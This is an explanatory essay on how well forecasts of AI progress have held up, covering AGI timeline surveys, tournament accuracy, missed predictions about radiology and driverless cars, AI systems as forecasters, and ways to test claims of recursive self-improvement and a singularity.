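LEAP's experts also forecast how important AI will be by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The last two add up to a 35% chance of AI at least as important as agriculture, which would count as transformative AI. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The two figures come from different kinds of average, but they suggest that some experts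 expect AI to transform society before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI.

### Different definitions or different beliefs?

The dates in the table below range from 2028 to 2098. The 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers comes from the news site Cybernews, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes the poll's results.

| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Middle or stated date |
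|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI has every human cognitive capability | 2028 or 2029 |
| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 2029–2031 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI meets LEAP's definition of AGI | 2047, if before 2100 |
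| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

Definitions probably explain much of the difference between the Cybernews poll and LEAP. A "wide range" of tasks is a much lower standard than nearly all tasks in every non-physical occupation. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five, for a total of 66%. More than half also thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held both views. With only 103 respondents, the poll can't show much about the whole field.

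Definitions don't explain why LEAP's experts gave a later date for AGI than the AI Impacts respondents gave for machines that can do every task. LEAP's AGI is easier to achieve in that it doesn't have to do physical work and can cost five times as much as a person. It also has to beat very good professionals and be on sale, and the panel has to agree that it exists, which might take a while. But machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people would meet most of LEAP's definition. The remaining difference must come from the people asked, the wording or the way each survey combines its answers. LEAP's experts answered over a year later, so the difference can't be due to their having less recent evidence.

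Definitions don't explain Hassabis's date either, since his standard is at least as high as LEAP's but his date is about 20 years earlier. He isn't unusual among people at the leading companies. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The staff clearly expect faster progress, but neither result is an AGI date, since one discovery is much less than AGI and Anthropic's work isn't typical of all jobs.

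### Learning or instability?

When a survey's forecast date moves by 13 years in 14 months, the respondents may have learned something, or their answers may never have been very firm. The second explanation seems more likely because the changes differed so much in size. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 narrower tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

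These changes look more consistent as percentages. The expected wait fell by 35% for both HLMI (from 37 years to 24) and full automation (from 142 years to 93). By December 2024 it had fallen by another 25% for HLMI and 20% for full automation. Respondents seem to have shortened their whole timescale, which moves more distant dates by more years.

Some of the survey's answers have stayed the same. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. If the HLMI date had moved only because different people replied, these answers would probably have moved too, though medians at round numbers can hide small changes. So the shift in 2023 was probably a real change of opinion in response to new AI systems. The new date may still be wrong, because respondents could have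 underestimated progress before ChatGPT or overreacted to it afterwards.

LEAP can rule out a change of respondents more directly, because 264 experts and superforecasters answered its question about AI's importance in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. Their averages rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for the superforecasters. Individual answers moved more, with 15% of participants raising their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one, but most of these large changes cancelled out in the group's average.

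The HLMI date has moved earlier in every round since 2016, which is consistent with respondents updating too slowly. People who expect to move their date earlier next year already have a reason to, so they should move it now. Three changes are too few to prove that respondents are failing to do this.

Some prominent forecasters made the same kind of change in November 2026. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo then said he expected an intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders couldn't check how strong it was. The blogger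 thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but thought people should have moved them months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly they were progressing. If he is right, much of November's change was a late response to evidence forecasters already had.

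## How well have recent forecasts of AI progress held up?

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but many of the people who made them have also predicted smaller developments whose dates have passed. The most carefully studied set of these predictions comes from the XPT, the 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared those answers with the 169 participants' forecasts.

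Participants badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems later achieved. The figures come from *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
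| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each column as one person's forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score on these four results is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. But the four errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because all four results depended on how quickly language models would improve.

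Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress earlier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a forecasting contest that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021. The contestants expected the best model to score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored about 50% that month. Forecasters were too low again in a second contest, for 2023, but Steinhardt's own forecasts were good. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast range and the result on MMLU, another benchmark, at the 66th, where the 50th is the median. This is only one person and two questions, but it suggests that someone who had studied the first mistake could correct for it.

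The XPT participants expected too much from climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

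The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. That made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology, which may partly explain why the two groups did about equally well overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

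However, individual participants did not beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend. Someone who wants a forecast for the next few years should therefore compare the panel's median with the trend, and favor the trend unless the panel has a good reason to depart from it.

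### The milestones AI researchers predicted

A longer test comes from 2016, when AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers about when AI would reach human level and 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared their median dates for the narrower milestones with what had happened. By his count, the researchers had been too pessimistic about six milestones and too optimistic about six. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not. They had also predicted that AI would write a high school history essay in 2023, which Alexander graded as exactly right.

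When AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, the answers were much less accurate. Nine milestones happened earlier than the new median dates, and none happened on time or late. Eight of the nine came so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. Some had happened before the survey. For example, the AI Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027.

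Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something AI could already do. Alexander checked this with five milestones that, according to a group of judges, ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years, about as long as they gave other hard problems, so that assumption can't fully explain the forecasts. Alexander's check doesn't rule out that the judges were more lenient than the respondents. A researcher might reasonably think that an AI that answers open-ended questions well most of the time still isn't better than an expert.

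Alexander suspects that the 2016 panel was partly lucky. In both surveys, researchers placed easy-sounding milestones about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about 50 years away. Someone who always answers "six years" will be only one year off if the event happens in seven years, but five years off if they give the same answer six years later. If the researchers had repeated the same distances, every predicted date would have moved six years later between the surveys, and if they had held firm beliefs about the dates and learned nothing new, none would have moved. The median date moved three years later, halfway between the two.

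In 2016, researchers were about right on average because they expected too little from AI in some areas and too much in others. The six milestones that came earlier than forecast involved language, speech, vision and code. Most of the late ones were games, such as StarCraft and Angry Birds, or physical work, such as folding laundry. In the 2022 survey, the order in which researchers expected milestones to be reached had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

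Alexander's 2023 count wasn't final, because a milestone with a median date of 2026 could already count as early but couldn't yet count as late. Nine of the 2016 milestones had that median date and hadn't happened when he wrote, including assembling any Lego set and producing a Top 40 song. Any still unmet at the end of 2026 will make the panel look more optimistic.

In mathematics, by contrast, progress has come sooner than forecast. In 2016 the researchers' median date for AI matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a very hard undergraduate mathematics competition, was 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90. This is the company's own result, but even allowing a few years for doubt, the 2016 date was more than 20 years too late. The 2022 respondents came much closer,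 with a median of 2027.

Experienced forecasters also seem to find AI harder than other subjects. Alexander reports an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make scored forecasts. Of these questions, 56 were about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a formula that estimates an event's chance from how often it has happened so far. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points across all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. Alexander acknowledges that the AI questions may simply have been harder.

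### LEAP's first results

LEAP's panel answered its questions after several years of these surprises, so its members could have corrected for them. At the end of 2025, they forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached the 2030 forecast of 33% by the time the panel's results came out.

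The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to about two problems, three too few. They still underestimated progress, as in 2022. The panel was also divided, and the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

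In spring 2026, LEAP's members did better on a question about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

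The Forecasting Research Institute noted that AI had already passed the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found no newer figure in METR's data file on 6 October. The median forecasts will probably turn out too low, but the measurement is too rough to judge small errors with much confidence. Metavert gives the 80% horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, as about 70 minutes, with a plausible range of 27 to 170 minutes. The range at a 50% success rate is even wider, 5 to 66 hours according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, because the model could already do some of METR's hardest tasks.

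### Radiologists, driverless cars and code

Some of the best-known recent forecasts, by contrast, expected progress too soon. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years have now passed, and hospitals still need radiologists. In 2025, American training programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. This is a fair description of his technical claim, and AI systems do match specialists at finding some conditions on some kinds of scan. But his advice was about jobs, and radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans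 to do and take responsibility for the result, so a hospital that followed his advice in 2016 would have been short of staff.

Companies were just as wrong about driverless cars. Ford said in 2016 that it would have fully driverless cars in a taxi service in 2021, but it shut down the venture developing them in 2022. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. The roboticist Rodney Brooks reported in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Tesla's taxis still had a person in the car or following behind in July 2026. Google's sister company Waymo does run a taxi service without drivers. It operated in five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

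A forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is harder to grade. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. In October 2025 he said the 90% forecast had come true at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. It clearly hadn't come true for programming in general. In spring 2025, the heads of Microsoft and Google had put the share at their own companies at roughly 30%. Most people who heard "90% of code" would have taken it to mean everyone's code, and on that reading the six-month forecast was wrong.

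The share of code that AI writes is also an unreliable measure of how much faster people work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used its models mainly as assistants in October 2026. In informal polls, staff guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence and estimated a speedup of only about twofold for the company as a whole.

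### A sceptic's scorecard

Brooks has kept one of the most detailed public records of any forecaster in the field. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, robotics, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most predict that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date. For example, he predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In July 2026 he marked this prediction correct ahead of time, because he didn't think Waymo could expand from ten cities to 50 in a year.

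In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they were below 8.5%. He also expected regular suborbital tourist flights by 2026, but both companies in the business have paused flights.

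He partly foresaw the most important change. He predicted that a widely accepted "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and large language models arrived in that period. But he says he had no idea it would be language models. He had also expected it to go beyond deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and language models are built with deep learning.

Brooks's record is better evidence of slow deployment than of his ability to predict dates. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if something happens too soon, so it still counts as correct if the technology arrives 50 years after the date he gave. He also gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how confident he was in each prediction.

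Brooks also grades his own predictions, and one of his rules favors him. When a technology seems to have arrived before his date but people are secretly helping it, he calls the case "hemming and hawing" and doesn't count his prediction as wrong. He predicted that no driverless taxi would take passengers between places of their choice in a major US city before 2032. Waymo's customers would probably say it does this now, but Brooks leaves the prediction open because remote staff advise the cars and other workers go out to shut doors that passengers left open.

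His objection has some merit. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and, at some of them, sent requests for staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. But the staff aren't driving the cars. Someone in 2018 who wanted to know when they could take a taxi with nobody at the wheel would have been badly misled by the answer "2032".

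### How AI 2027 is doing

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published in April 2025, describes AI progress month by month until superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. Early in 2026, they graded its predictions for 2025. They found that the quantities they could measure had grown at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of its descriptions of AI systems were on schedule. If everything ran at 65% of that pace, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become about 49, and superintelligence would arrive around May 2029.

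By November 2026, other people were assessing the scenario and reaching opposite conclusions. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of task AI can do in real research. In OpenAI's own work, the length of task AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend implied. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that AI research at Anthropic was speeding up several months ahead of the scenario.

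Naam and Zvi can both be right, because they looked at different things in different companies. Naam asked how long a messy real-world task can be before AI fails at it too often. Zvi relied on METR's estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks. That estimate is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. According to Infobae, METR also warned that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier comparison period.

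Even with these doubts, the speed-up surprised some well-informed people. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the top of his range was at the bottom of METR's. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred on several measures, but it was closer than most forecasts on the speed-up. Its boldest claims are about 2027 and can't be checked yet.

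### Do experts underestimate tests and overestimate adoption?

Many of these errors fit a pattern in which experts underestimate progress on tests and overestimate practical use. AI beat the forecasts on mathematics, exams and programming problems, while Hinton and the car companies expected it to change working life too soon. The climate results fit too, since the XPT participants were too optimistic about prices and the amount of equipment in operation. Brooks thinks people make these errors because they confuse the speeds of research, hype, deployment and economic change, although each depends on different things.

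The rule that forecasts are too low on tests and too high on adoption is flawed partly because it compares different groups of people. The low forecasts on tests mostly came from panels answering questions someone else had chosen. The high forecasts on adoption came from famous individuals, several of whom had products to sell. We remember those forecasts because they were so wrong, while radiologists who said in 2016 that little would change in ten years are rarely quoted.

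Experts have also overestimated progress on some tests. In 2016, respondents to AI Impacts' survey expected faster progress than occurred on StarCraft, Angry Birds and several Atari games, all of which have clear scores. The underestimates are mostly about what language models can do, so they may reflect a mistake about one technology that forecasters will eventually correct, as Steinhardt seems to have done.

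A fair test would ask one panel about both, as LEAP is doing. In the same survey as the programming question, its experts forecast that the total capacity of the world's largest data centres would reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. They also expected people with at most a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at 15 top technology companies through 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The experts also gave 2026 forecasts for both questions, so the first results are due soon. Until then, it is sensible to use the rule to discount an executive's promises about adoption, but there is little evidence for applying the same discount to a panel's median.

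### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves, and researchers have started to compare them with people. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a test that keeps generating new questions about future events. Nobody knows the answers yet, so they can't leak in through a model's training data or a web search, as they can in studies that use settled questions.

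On ForecastBench, language models have overtaken the public but not the superforecasters. The median member of the public ranked second only to the superforecasters when the test began, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. The best model then, GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend and projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

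LEAP's panel expected AI to take longer to beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said it would happen by 2028, the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. The Institute called superforecasters the most "bullish" group on this question, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to the word. Many of those who gave early dates also said winning wouldn't mean much. The superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on how the scores are adjusted for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to figures helps more than judgement. New systems also enter every two weeks, and one could eventually beat the score by luck.

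Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in this dispute. But its objections are specific, and several also appear in the Institute's full report. They don't all favour the same conclusion, since one superforecaster thought the last part of the gap would be "brutally hard" for AI to close. On questions taken from prediction markets, where data alone helps less, Good Judgment reports that the nearest AI system scored almost 50% worse than the superforecasters.

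Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions over the same months and the systems can't see the professionals' answers. The professionals, working as a team, beat a team of the best systems in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of those wins could have been chance. Their lead was larger at the end than at the beginning. As of May 2026, they were still ahead of every individual system, and Metaculus's trend suggested AI would catch up around June 2027.

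How AI compares with ordinary participants at forecasting depends on which participants we count. In Metaculus's spring 2026 cup, one AI system came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%, but most participants answered only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, 33rd place is below the middle.

The choice between mean and median can also change whether experts or AI appear to forecast better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) concludes that experts "significantly outperform" AI, with a Brier score of 0.0225 compared with 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3 (lower is better). But 0.0225 is the experts' median score, which someone would get by giving 85% to the right answer. Their mean was 0.1573, because a few confident mistakes raised it sharply. If o3's figure is a mean, as Brier scores usually are, the experts did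 slightly worse than o3. The experts also answered only a subset of the questions, which may have been easier or harder than the rest, so the study can't show which side forecasts better.

Nearly all these comparisons use questions that close within months. Good Judgment points out that most of ForecastBench's longer-range questions, which depend more on judgement, are still open. An AI system that matches superforecasters at predicting next month's share prices therefore has no more of a track record than they do at predicting when AGI will arrive.

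## Can claims about superintelligence and the singularity be tested in advance?

The forecasts scored so far concern test results, prices and products. Claims about the singularity are much harder to check. In 1965 I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Nobody has yet built a machine that would show whether he was right, but researchers can test parts of the claim before one exists, and in 2026 they had some measurements.

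### Obstacles to testing

An outside view needs similar past cases, such as the accident records that an insurer uses to judge a new driver. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that superintelligent AI has no such cases. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it. This objection undermines precise figures, such as a 3% chance of extinction, but not Karnofsky's more cautious use of history, because he concluded only that another great transition would have precedents.

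A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate the damage. Forecasters have no such theory for superintelligence or AGI.

Inconsistent definitions also make these claims hard to test. A note from METR (2026) lists three uses of "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI improving AI. Some people use the term for any feedback loop of this kind, some only for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, and some only for a process that runs without people. It is already happening under the first definition but not under the last.

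Forecasters can set a narrow test in advance, but it may not measure what they want to predict. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with the forecast, but only because the test required no more than good results in mathematics, physics and computer science exams. One XPT question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. It will have a clear answer, but that answer depends on one man's judgement.

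Many of the dates are also too distant for forecasters to get any feedback. Someone who was 40 when they estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 in the XPT would be 118 when the question closed. Extinction forecasts can also be scored only if humanity survives, so the best score will go to whoever gave the lowest probability, even if the risk was high and we were lucky.

A long forecasting record on other subjects may not show who judges small risks well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster greatly overstates a one-in-a-million risk, but when the event doesn't happen, the error adds only 0.0001 to their Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

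That number is so large partly because they assume the two people answer different questions, so luck affects them differently. If both answered the same questions, the other assumptions would give a figure closer to 80,000, including about 800 on events with a true chance below 1%. That is still a huge number, and someone good at judging other rare events might not be good at judging AI.

### Four links in the argument

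A singularity claim is easier to test if we split it into links. For example, the prediction that AI will take over AI research, speed up its own development and become superintelligent depends on all four links in the table.

| Link | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do AI research | AI finds improvements as good as those of human researchers, unaided and at the same cost | It keeps needing people to choose problems and fix failures |
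| The gains feed back strongly enough | Each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, with the same staff and computers | Each doubling takes longer |
| No bottleneck stops the process | Progress stays fast after computing power stops growing | More AI researchers bring little progress without more computing power |
| The result exceeds human ability widely | AI overtakes people even at work that is hard to check | Gains stay within coding, mathematics and similar tasks |

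The first link has the most evidence, much of it collected by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They report that leading models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people had between 8 and 40 hours, but rarely solved complex debugging problems. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its own researchers. Its Mythos Preview model did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with half the time for its 2025 models.

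The companies also report how much their researchers use AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff moved from copying short pieces of code from chatbots to using agents that edit whole files. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes.

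Lines of code and spending don't measure how many useful discoveries the researchers made. They may write more code than they need, or spend more because their employer pays. The companies also choose which figures to publish, and outsiders can't check them. In one survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

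*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating AI's growing share of AI R&D work as proof of a self-sustaining process, because AI agents may mostly be making the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares these agents to a robot that helps someone pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it is still useful, but only until it has picked the apples there.

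### How strong is the feedback?

Good assumed that the second link follows from the first, but even if AI does all the research, new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Imagine a laboratory with a fixed number of computers, where AI does all the research and takes 12 months to double the efficiency of the training methods. If the improved AI completes the next two doublings in ten months and then about eight, progress accelerates. If they take 14 months and then 16, progress slows down.

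Cunningham and colleagues turned this into a condition that researchers can measure. Progress sustains its own acceleration when:

(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI ability) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The paper sets the first term at 1 because training efficiency and the resources going into research had both roughly tripled each year. It measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. On that index, the third term is about 6.5, so tripling training efficiency adds about seven points.

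The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive. A company could test this by giving the two models to randomly chosen teams.

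No such experiment exists, so the paper makes a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff believed, it rose about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold rise over the same 16 points.

This result is fragile. The 9% is an average, and the authors think the effect of each point is growing. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, for example, the recent rate would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they cite has training efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if research inputs still tripled. But METR's researchers estimate that the overall speed-up at Anthropic is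 only about twofold. A twofold productivity gain would mean about 4% per point, below either threshold.

In the METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even a clear result for one model wouldn't settle whether the second link holds, because *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires the gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next.

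At least one forecast about this link has an early deadline. In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

### Bottlenecks and breadth

Even strong feedback could stop if AI researchers run out of something they need, most obviously computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments. A million AI researchers with good ideas would still have to share the same chips to test those ideas. Economists have tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

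AI may also speed up only part of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by half and then stops falling. Some improvements also have natural limits. A program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. In either case, a short burst of progress could look like the start of a singularity.

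A third concern is that new methods may work mainly on very large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that efficiency in the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Better methods might therefore bring less progress without more computing power. But the difference may exist because companies were building large models and looked for methods that suited them. If growth in computing power slows, we'll learn more by seeing whether progress continues.

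Some research steps also have to happen in order, however many AI researchers are available. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by the economist Phil Trammell arguing that this could delay a singularity even after AI research is automated. According to the METR note, the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of the bottlenecks it considers.

The fourth link is that the process produces superintelligence, not just very good AI researchers. To speed up its own development, AI needs only the abilities useful in AI research. It could therefore improve rapidly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, while making little progress in work with no quick test of success.

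So far, the effects of AI on the wider economy look small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is weak evidence against the fourth link, because firms that hardly use a capable system will see little effect from it. Naam's finding that AI makes slower progress on messy research tasks than on METR's tests is more relevant.

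Splitting the claim into four links also helps us estimate how much a piece of news should change our view of the whole. Someone might give the links chances of 70%, 40%, 50% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier links hold. The chance that all four hold is then about 8%. If new evidence makes this person certain of the first link, that AI can do AI research, the overall chance rises only to 12%, unless the evidence also affects the other links. Most of what the companies publish concerns the first link. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to release figures on the others too, such as how quickly their training efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending between people, data and computing.

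### Would the trend have survived a different history?

Some forecasters skip these links and extend a historical trend instead. Armstrong and colleagues proposed examining such forecasts with a "counterfactual resiliency check", which involves imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have appeared. If a plausible accident would have broken the trend, the forecaster is either relying on a hidden assumption or has to reject the usual account of that history.

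Moore's law does well on this check. Computing kept improving as engineers switched from one kind of hardware to another, so it probably would have kept improving without any single invention. Armstrong and colleagues found it hard to imagine a technological civilisation lasting the past fifty years without exponential progress in computing. They identified a free market as a possible hidden assumption, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones.

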